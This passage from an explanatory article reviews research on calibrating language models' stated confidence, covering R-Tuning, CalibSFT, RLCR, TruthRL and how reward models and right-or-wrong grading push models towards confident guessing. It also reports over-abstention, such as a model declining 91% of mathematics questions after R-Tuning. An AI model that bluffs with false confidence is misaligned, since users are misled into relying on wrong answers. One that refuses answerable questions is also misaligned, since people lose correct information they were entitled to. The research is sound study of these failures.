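| LLaMA-13B | 28% | 12% | 97% |

Comparing the middle column with the base model gives mixed evidence on whether ordinary SFT makes bluffing more common. Two of the three models refused less often after SFT, and the third refused more often. The same split appeared on two other sets of unanswerable questions.

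### Abstaining too often

A model that refused everything would score 100% on unanswerable questions. R-Tuning also measures accuracy on the questions a model does answer, which tends to rise as the model answers fewer. Neither measure includes the questions a model refused but could have answered. The loss of correct information can be large. When Becker and colleagues rewrote demonstrations to fit a model's knowledge, the model lost half of its supported claims along with most of its unsupported ones.

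One cause is the labelling rule. A variant of R-Tuning asks each question ten times and labels the half with the most varied answers "unsure", whatever the model's accuracy. If the model would get 80% of the questions right, only 20% can be wrong, so at least 30% of all the demonstrations would attach "unsure" to something the model knows. The variant often ranked answers better than the original R-Tuning, but a good ranking doesn't determine the point at which a model should stop answering.

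The other cause is the mix of questions in the training set, which can make a model miscalibrated even when every label is right. Suppose half of the model's answers in the training set are wrong, and some sign of trouble in its reasoning is four times as common in wrong answers as in right ones. When the sign appears, the answer has a 20% chance of being right, and the model learns to give that figure. Now suppose users ask easier questions, of which the model gets 95% right. The same sign then lowers the odds of a right answer only from 19 to 1 to 4.75 to 1, or an 83% chance, but the model will still give 20% or decline to answer.

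GPT-3 made this kind of error in the arithmetic experiment. Its median accuracy was 21% across the question types it was trained on and 65% across the types with several right answers, where it was underconfident. Developers who collect difficult questions to get plenty of failures to label should expect the same error.

### How few graded answers are enough

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, tested how much data a confidence signal needs. They used Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Mistral 7B and the assistant version of each. Each model answered questions from 16 datasets. They then trained an adapter on yes-or-no labels to predict whether a given answer was right.

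They tested the predictions on MMLU questions with and without the multiple-choice options. Without the options, the model had to write its own answer. On these open questions, about 1,000 graded answers were enough to beat the simpler methods, which included asking the model whether its answer was true and sampling it repeatedly. More data kept helping, but the gains were smaller after about 5,000 graded answers, and 1,000 worked almost as well as 20,000.

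Adding a penalty for moving too far from the original model's predictions lowered the average ECE from 0.30 to 0.11, while the ranking of right answers above wrong ones barely changed. Training a small classifier on the model's internal vectors, without changing the model, worked on multiple-choice questions but not well on open ones.

The signal carried over to subjects that the training data hardly covered, and from open questions to multiple choice. Kapoor and colleagues tested whether the models had only learned which topics are hard. They kept the labels but replaced the models' answers with wrong ones, so that only the question could predict the label. Models trained this way did surprisingly well, though clearly worse than those trained on the real answers. So the signal came partly from recognizing hard questions and partly from examining the answer.

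The model judging the answers also didn't have to be the one that gave them. Mistral 7B predicted which of Llama 2 7B's answers were right better than Llama did. This only slightly weakens the claim that uncertainty training must be specific to one model, because the labels still recorded which answers Llama got right and wrong, and grading a different model's answers would have produced different labels.

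These thousand examples take much less human work to produce than LIMA's, because the model writes the answers and another model can grade them. But they don't produce an assistant that admits uncertainty. One set of weights answers and another supplies the probability, so the answer sounds as sure as before, and users learn of the uncertainty only if the developer shows them the probability. Seeing it can help users. In a preliminary study with 181 people, participants relied on an assistant's answers more when its calibrated confidence was high, and the weakest participants benefited most. Kapoor and colleagues point out that training one model to do both jobs is harder, because the right labels change as the model learns.

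### Confidence on every answer, reasoning from the right ones

CalibSFT trains one model to do both. Wang, Luo and colleagues designed it as preparation for reinforcement learning, but their paper, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), also reports what it does on its own. They started with Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model that nearly always states one of a few high confidence values, even when it is wrong.

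They sampled 50 responses to each mathematics question. Let $q$ be the share that were right, and let $z$ be 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one. They replaced the confidence at the end of each response with

$$c = \tfrac{1}{2}q + \tfrac{1}{2}z$$

For a question that the model solves 60% of the time, right responses are labeled 80% and wrong ones 30%. The average label is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30%, or 60%, so the labels remain accurate for the question as a whole. On any question, right responses are labeled at least 50% and wrong ones at most 50%. Training on these labels also encourages the model to pick up on differences between its good and bad attempts.

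Fine-tuning on whole responses would cause two problems. The model would learn to reproduce wrong solutions, and the few tokens that state the confidence would count for almost nothing beside thousands of tokens of reasoning. CalibSFT therefore splits the loss into two averages with equal weight:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,L_{\text{reasoning and answer}}(\text{right responses}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,L_{\text{confidence}}(\text{all responses})$$

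Wrong responses have to stay in the second term because they supply all the labels below 50%. Without them, the model would never be trained to express serious doubt.

The researchers tested these choices on eight mathematics benchmarks. The last column gives the AUROC, which is the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one. An AUROC of 50% is no better than guessing.

| What the model learns from | Accuracy | ECE | Ranking |
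|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 59.3% | 0.34 | 72% |
| Confidence only, all responses | 43.6% | 0.17 | 75% |
| Everything, all responses, one average | 58.5% | 0.28 | 62% |
| Everything, all responses, two averages | 58.5% | 0.17 | 77% |
| Everything, right responses only, two averages | 59.9% | 0.17 | 78% |
| CalibSFT | 58.5% | 0.14 | 80% |

Separating the two averages improved calibration the most, and learning confidence from wrong responses as well as right ones added a few more points. Accuracy was the same with and without imitating wrong reasoning, so there is less support for the case against imitating it. That may be because the wrong solutions were the model's own, so imitating them changed little. Training on confidence alone lowered accuracy by 16 points, which suggests that the reasoning part of the loss also keeps the model from changing too much, as the penalty did for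 Kapoor and colleagues.

Outside mathematics, the training lowered the model's confidence but made it a worse guide to which answers were correct. On eight sets of general questions, ECE fell from 0.47 to 0.25, but the ranking score also fell, from 66% to 61%. The original model was far too confident on most of these questions, so lowering its confidence almost anywhere would have reduced ECE. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline in ranking to the limited generalisation of supervised training, and the reinforcement learning that followed usually reversed it.

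Fine-tuning made calibration worse on easy questions. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, the fine-tuned model was right 94.6% of the time, but its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.31. For the ECE to be that high, its average stated confidence must have been between 64% and 75%. An assistant that answered only when it was more than 75% sure would have withheld many correct solutions. The model's Brier score was 0.26 on GSM8K and 0.33 on DROP, a reading test where it was right 80% of the time. Both are worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% every time.

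The mix of training questions probably explains much of this. The researchers selected the same number of responses for each of 100 confidence values, so the average label was about 50%, far below the model's accuracy on easy tests. They balanced the values to prepare for reinforcement learning, which can't reinforce a confidence value the model never states.

CalibSFT isn't a small-data method either. Its final training set had 34,900 responses, selected from about 1.8 million. Generating the 1.8 million took about 147 hours of GPU time, while the fine-tuning took 9. Generating fifty attempts at each of a thousand questions would take much less compute, but nobody has shown that a thousand labels would work as well.

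### Errors a model makes every time

A model may learn to predict its accuracy without learning to detect its errors. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would give the right option. The questions covered medicine, arithmetic and a range of academic subjects, and the researchers kept whole topics out of training to use in the tests.

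Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, confidence measured by a trained readout of the models' internal vectors had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because only the first is based on what the models wrote. Still, the training clearly taught the models something, and the researchers wanted to know what.

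They compared the predictions with accuracy and with consistency, which measures how far a model concentrates its probability on one option. If $p$ is its distribution over $M$ options and $H$ is entropy, then

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log M}$$

A model that assigns a 25% probability to each of four options has a consistency of zero. A model that assigns 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the others has a consistency of 0.88. The second model looks much more certain by this measure, even though it is much less likely to answer correctly.

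On new medical and academic topics, the models' trained confidence tracked the consistency of their answers more closely than their accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B on medicine, confidence correlated 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. Its confidence was high both on questions it nearly always got right and on many it nearly always got wrong in the same way. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of chance, even on the many questions where its accuracy was far lower.

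Arithmetic gave the opposite result. The same model's confidence followed accuracy almost perfectly (0.99) on easy multiplications, a category left out of training. But the training data included harder multiplications and easy additions, so the test questions were hardly new. When models trained on arithmetic predicted their accuracy on medical or academic questions, they too relied on consistency.

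On medical and academic questions, the models learned to follow consistency early. They learned to predict their accuracy on the training questions only later, and that skill did not extend to the new topics. Yax and colleagues compare it to knowing someone's taste in films, which is little help in predicting their taste in food.

Checking whether a model answers consistently is still useful because it catches cases where the model varies between several names or dates, and many fabrications are of that kind. It can't catch a misconception that the model absorbed from its training text and repeats every time. The model wouldn't hedge on that answer either, because none of the signals it has learned to use distinguish the misconception from a fact.

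This is compatible with the transfer to new subjects that Kapoor and colleagues found. A signal based partly on consistency would still rank answers usefully in new subjects, but it would miss the same kinds of errors in every subject. Their models also had an advantage because they were given the answer before judging it.

### What to expect from a thousand examples

A small set can easily teach the form of hedging, since 50 examples in a prompt taught GPT-3 to attach reasonable confidences to its arithmetic. About a thousand graded answers can also produce a usable confidence signal, at least in a separate adapter. The models that fell back on consistency had trained on between 10,000 and 108,000 questions, so a smaller set would probably teach a model the form of hedging but little about its own limits on new subjects.

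A developer with only a thousand examples should choose the questions as carefully as the labels. The questions should cover the subjects users will ask about, because a model learns its actual error rate only on questions similar to those it was trained on. They should also be about as hard for the model as users' questions are, or it will learn to doubt too much or too little. LIMA used varied examples so that one style of answering would carry over to every subject. Style does carry over, but what a model learns from its past mistakes is mostly useful on questions like the ones it got wrong.

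## Rewards that discourage or encourage admitting uncertainty

Schulman thought that reinforcement learning, not imitation, should teach a model when to admit that it doesn't know. Whether reinforcement learning does this depends on the reward. Human preferences and right-or-wrong grading, two common rewards, tend to discourage models from admitting uncertainty, but researchers have also designed rewards that encourage it.

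### How hedged answers score

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang et al., 2024) used an open reward model to score differently worded answers to questions about capital cities. Plain statements such as "It's Nouakchott" averaged 4.03, answers that expressed certainty averaged 0.82, and hedged answers, such as those with "I think it's", averaged −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the 5.9-point gap between plain and hedged answers implies that people would prefer the plain one more than 99% of the time.

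Human raters' preferences were much weaker. In the datasets used to train that reward model, hedges appeared in 5.0% of the answers that raters rejected and 4.5% of those they chose. When one answer in a pair was hedged and the other plain, raters chose the plain one about 9% more often. If that means a split of 54.5 to 45.5, a reward model that fitted these choices exactly would separate the two by only 0.18 points. The reward model therefore seems to have greatly exaggerated the raters' bias, at least on short questions. Hedged answers may also have been wrong more often, which would have given raters a good reason to prefer plain ones.

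Leaving out hedges misleads people. In the same study, 25 participants saw only the beginning of each of an assistant's answers to hard trivia questions, then decided whether to rely on it. They relied on about 90% of the plain answers, a similar share of those that began by claiming certainty, and only about 10% of the hedged ones.

The researchers also compared three models from the GPT-3 family. The base model and an SFT version used hedges more often than expressions of certainty. DaVinci003, the RLHF model that LIMA beat, did the opposite.

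In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found a similar bias when confidence was stated as a number. They added a confidence score of 7 to 10 out of 10 to one copy of an answer and 0 to 3 to another. The reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, even when raters had rejected the answer.

They then trained a Llama 3 8B model that had already been through SFT. In one version of RLHF, a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for a confidence score, so the reward model scored stated confidence directly. The table shows results for models answering without reasoning first. "Ranking" is again the AUROC.

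| Training | CommonsenseQA, ECE | CommonsenseQA, ranking | TruthfulQA, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.21 | 59% | 0.46 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 0.17 | 58% | 0.43 |
| RLHF with requests for confidence | 0.22 | 51% | 0.55 |
| The same, with a corrected reward model | 0.12 | 56% | 0.40 |
| RLHF with an adjusted reward | 0.05 | 58% | 0.35 |

Leng and colleagues write that ordinary RLHF made calibration worse than SFT, but for Llama it lowered ECE in 9 of their 12 tests, partly because accuracy rose. When Llama reasoned through school mathematics problems, its accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and its ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26. If it was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence still rose, from 98.5% to 99.6%. The damage is clearer when the reward model scored the confidence itself, which then became almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

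The corrected reward model had learned to prefer high confidence on answers that raters chose and low confidence on answers they rejected. The adjusted reward works differently. It scores the answer without its confidence, giving $\hat r$, and then adds a term that depends on the stated confidence $s$, on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\bar r$ is a running average of recent scores. An answer that scores one point above average gains another point if the model states 100% confidence and loses one if it states 0%. Because the formula is linear in $s$, a model does best by stating 100% when it expects an above-average score and 0% when it expects a below-average one. Training improved calibration in practice, but a model that fully maximised this reward would never say "60%". Both methods also treat a good score from a reward model as a sign that an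 answer is right, which it often isn't.

### Grading "I don't know" as a wrong answer

Replacing human preferences with a check of the final answer removes the raters' bias but usually rewards guessing, because most such checks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech prove in *Why language models hallucinate* that abstaining is never the best policy under this grading, whatever the model believes about the answer. Abstaining always scores zero, but one of the finitely many possible answers is right, so at least one has a positive chance of scoring a point. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance. In the formula for the abstention threshold, this grading is the case where the penalty for an error is zero.

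*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists MMLU-Pro, GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam among the widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. Developers who use such tests to choose between versions of a model will tend to choose the one that guesses. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers often uses the same grading in its reward, so it directly pushes the model towards guessing.

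The OpenAI paper suggests changing how benchmarks score errors, which would address both problems if developers also changed the rewards they use in training. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose publishing a calibration score beside each benchmark result. This is easier to adopt and could be done alongside the first change, but it would not change the reward for guessing during training.

### Asking RLHF models for a number

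A model trained with RLHF may still be able to report its uncertainty. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama-2-70B-Chat on trivia, science questions and TruthfulQA. They compared the probability each model stated with how often its most common answer came up in ten samples. They used sampling because most of these models did not expose token probabilities, though people sometimes cite the result as a comparison with token probabilities.

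Stated confidence was usually better calibrated than sampled confidence, with no extra training. On trivia, GPT-4's ECE was 0.02 for stated confidence and 0.08 for sampled confidence. The older Claude was an exception on the science questions, where a single stated probability was worse calibrated than sampled confidence. Asking for several guesses, each with a probability, and using the most probable one improved calibration. With four guesses, GPT-4's ECE on the science questions fell from 0.20 to 0.06. Reasoning step by step before stating a confidence did not help.

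This fits the finding that a linear map can recover much of a base model's confidence from an assistant's internal vectors. Reward training seems to leave information about uncertainty in the model, and a suitable prompt can get it to express some of this information. But users rarely ask about certainty, and when Zhou, Hwang and colleagues gave nine assistants exam questions without asking about it, only about 5% of the answers expressed any confidence or doubt.

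Later models did not always follow this pattern. On SimpleQA, o1-preview's sampled confidence was better calibrated than its stated confidence. Tian and colleagues had no SFT-only versions of the commercial models, so their study can't show whether RLHF made stated confidence better or worse.

### A reward with three values

The simplest remedy is to give abstention its own score. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Suppose the model writes one wrong answer and one "I don't know" to the same question. Under right-or-wrong grading, both get the same score, so the model learns nothing from the comparison. Under the three-valued reward, "I don't know" scores higher than the wrong answer and becomes more likely. A right answer scores higher still.

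The researchers compared this with SFT on the same training questions from CRAG, a set of factual questions. Plain SFT used the true answers. For their version of R-Tuning, they asked the model each question 256 times and replaced the true answer with "I don't know" if every attempt was wrong. Another version used the same rule but trained the model on its own reasoning instead of bare answers. The table gives averages over four sets of questions that the models answered from memory, and the models declined the rest.

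| Training | Llama 3.1 8B, right | Llama 3.1 8B, wrong | Qwen2.5 7B, right | Qwen2.5 7B, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | 32.1% | 53.1% | 22.7% | 61.4% |
| SFT, true answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 21.3% | 78.7% |
| SFT, with "I don't know" (R-Tuning) | 19.9% | 33.5% | 9.8% | 11.3% |
| SFT, own reasoning, with "I don't know" | 31.7% | 56.8% | 23.8% | 48.4% |
| RLHF | 20.7% | 57.8% | 21.8% | 62.5% |
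| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 28.6% | 70.6% |
| Three-valued reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 18.6% | 12.9% |

SFT on true answers and training with the right-or-wrong reward both nearly eliminated abstention. Imitation and reward training can therefore both make a model stop abstaining if neither gives it a reason to decline. RLHF barely changed the share of wrong answers for Qwen and raised it slightly for Llama.

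Training with the three-valued reward cut Llama's wrong answers by more than half and reduced its right answers by about one per hundred questions. Qwen made slightly fewer errors with R-Tuning than with the reward, but gave about half as many right answers. R-Tuning also made a model far too cautious outside its training subject. The model declined 91% of school mathematics questions after R-Tuning, compared with 3% after training with the three-valued reward.

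Rewards did better than SFT in this comparison, but the test was not quite fair to SFT. Plain SFT and R-Tuning trained the models on answers without reasoning, which probably explains why accuracy on the mathematics questions fell from 83% to 16% after plain SFT. The version that used the model's own reasoning avoids that problem, but its labels taught the model to answer any question it had got right even once in 256 attempts. The reward favours answering only when the chance of being right is above 50%. Demonstrations of declining every question where that chance was below 50% would have matched the reward more closely, but the main comparison doesn't include them.

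Rewards do have the advantage of adjusting as the model learns. The "I don't know" labels record what the model knew before training, so they become outdated. Adding these fixed labels to the three-valued reward didn't help, which the researchers attributed to the labels being outdated.

Developers can also set the threshold by changing $a$, the number of points earned for abstaining. Answering is worthwhile when $2p - 1 > a$, so the threshold is $(1+a)/2$. The researchers trained Llama with three values of $a$ and tested it on CRAG with retrieved documents in the prompt.

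| Points for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the threshold from 25% to 50% cut wrong answers by 7.5 points and right answers by only 1.1. Raising it to 75% removed more right answers than wrong ones, as expected, since the model should then also decline questions it has a 50–75% chance of getting right. The researchers conclude that $a = 0$ is best, but their main measure, right answers minus wrong ones, is the same as the reward with $a = 0$. If each abstention counted as half a right answer, the model trained with $a = 0.5$ would score highest.

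All of these runs began with assistants that already declined some questions, so the results don't show whether the reward would work on a model that never says "I don't know". Training can't reinforce a response the model never produces.

### A reward for accurate confidence

A three-valued reward tells the model when to answer but not how sure to sound. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model finish each answer with a probability and rewarded both. They call the method RLCR, for "reinforcement learning with calibration rewards". Let $z$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $q$ be the confidence the model states. The reward is

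$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

The second term is the Brier score for a single answer. A right answer given with 80% confidence gets a reward of 1 − 0.04, or 0.96, and a wrong one gets −0.64.

If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is never positive and is zero only when $q = p$, so the model maximizes its expected reward by stating its true probability. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. In the example of the obscure prize, answering "A" with 50% confidence earns 0.25 on average. Answering "A" with 90% confidence earns only 0.09, the same as answering "B" with its true probability of 30%. The ideal imitator, which picks an answer at random and sounds certain, averages $-0.24$.

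The first term is needed because a model rewarded on the Brier score alone could score perfectly by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. Logarithmic loss is also proper, but if it replaced the Brier score, an honest answer would earn more than a deliberately wrong one with 0% confidence only if it were more than about 65% likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove that the method works with any proper score whose penalties have a suitable upper limit.

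They trained a Qwen2.5-7B base model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs from many questions to create real uncertainty. For comparison, they trained another copy with a right-or-wrong reward, and trained a separate classifier to predict which of that copy's answers were right. The last two columns are averages over six other sets of questions.

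| Training | HotpotQA, accuracy | HotpotQA, ECE | Other questions, accuracy | Other questions, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After training on the right-or-wrong reward, the model's ECE on HotpotQA equalled its error rate, as it would if the model always said it was 100% sure. RLCR was almost as accurate and far better calibrated. Most of the improvement came from the reward, not from the extra reasoning about uncertainty. Asking the model trained on the right-or-wrong reward to analyse its uncertainty first lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while RLCR reached 0.09 even without that analysis.

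The main experiments don't include a model fine-tuned on demonstrations of its own confidence, so they can't show that rewards beat SFT for calibration. The closest comparison is the classifier, which learned from graded answers with an ordinary supervised loss. It did nearly as well as RLCR on HotpotQA. In a second experiment, on mathematics, the classifier matched RLCR's ECE of 0.10 and was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, by 78% to 67%. After training on HotpotQA, RLCR ranked answers better on the other questions, by 68% to 58%. The classifier also requires running a second large model.

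Damani and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on a small set of demonstrations before RLCR on mathematics. The demonstrations were analyses of uncertainty that DeepSeek R1 wrote for 500 of the base model's solutions. Adding this step improved how the model judged its answers, raising the ranking score from 67% to 78% and lowering ECE on other subjects from 0.25 to 0.18. But it also lowered accuracy on those subjects from 51% to 44%, perhaps because SFT made the model forget some of what it knew.

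Even with RLCR, calibration on unfamiliar questions was far from good, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on RLCR's reward by also using the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

### Demonstrations followed by rewards

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B to write paragraphs that express the right amount of doubt about each claim, and measured what each kind of training added. They first sampled many paragraphs on each topic from the base model. Claude 2 then summarised each topic's samples in one paragraph that stated each claim with a confidence based on how often it appeared. The researchers fine-tuned the base model on these summaries.

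The second stage, reinforcement learning, used questions with known answers. A reader model read the paragraph and assigned probabilities to the possible answers. The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true answer. The logarithm is safe here because the reward depends on the true answer, not on whichever answer the model chose. A paragraph of absurd claims would not help the reader model predict the true answer, so it would score badly. After this training, the model put a 75% chance on *Treasure Island* as the book in which a boy hides in an apple barrel, and 15% on *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*.

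The researchers also trained two models on paragraphs without confidence statements, one with SFT alone and one with SFT followed by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The table shows how accurate and well calibrated a simulated reader was after relying on each model's paragraphs.

| Training | TriviaQA, accuracy | TriviaQA, ECE | Science questions, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, ordinary paragraphs | 61.2% | 0.39 | 0.45 |
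| The same, then rewards for correct answers | 63.3% | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Eight summaries with confidence, in the prompt | 61.4% | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| SFT, summaries with confidence | 61.0% | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| The same, then rewards for calibration | 64.7% | 0.11 | 0.21 |

On trivia, most of the improvement came from the demonstrations. Replacing ordinary paragraphs with ones that expressed doubt lowered ECE by 0.22, and rewards lowered it by another 0.06. Rewards for correct answers alone hardly helped. Eight examples in a prompt, with no training, achieved more than half the improvement that SFT did. Rewards mattered more on the science questions, which differed from the training data. Tests with human readers on trivia gave nearly the same results as the simulated reader.

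The two stages also learned from different information. The summaries recorded only how consistently the base model made each claim, so they would express high confidence in a misconception that the model repeated every time. The rewards used the true answers, so they could correct such errors. Some of the gain from the second stage may therefore come from using the true answers rather than from reinforcement learning itself. A developer could include the same information in demonstrations by grading the model's claims before writing the summaries, though the labels would still go out of date during training.

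### What guessing rates reveal about training

Released models also differ greatly in how often they guess instead of declining to answer. On SimpleQA, o4-mini gave wrong answers to 99% of the questions it didn't get right, and gpt-5-thinking-mini to 33%, though the two got nearly the same number right.

A difference in knowledge is therefore unlikely to explain the gap. OpenAI probably chose to penalize wrong answers more heavily, relative to abstentions, in one model than in the other. In the TruthRL experiment, changing one number in the reward more than doubled the share of questions that Llama declined to answer.

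OpenAI has not disclosed the full training pipeline of either model, so it is unclear from the rates whether it made those choices through rewards or demonstrations. R-Tuning shows that demonstrations alone can make a model decline most questions. In experiments with earlier Gemini models, Google DeepMind found that SFT reproduced much of the finished assistants' behavior, but it did not test guessing on factual questions.

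A low rate can also come from general caution, as Claude 3 Haiku's apparently did on the same test. Telling good judgement from caution also requires the number of right answers, and tracing either one to demonstrations or rewards would require both figures after each stage of training.
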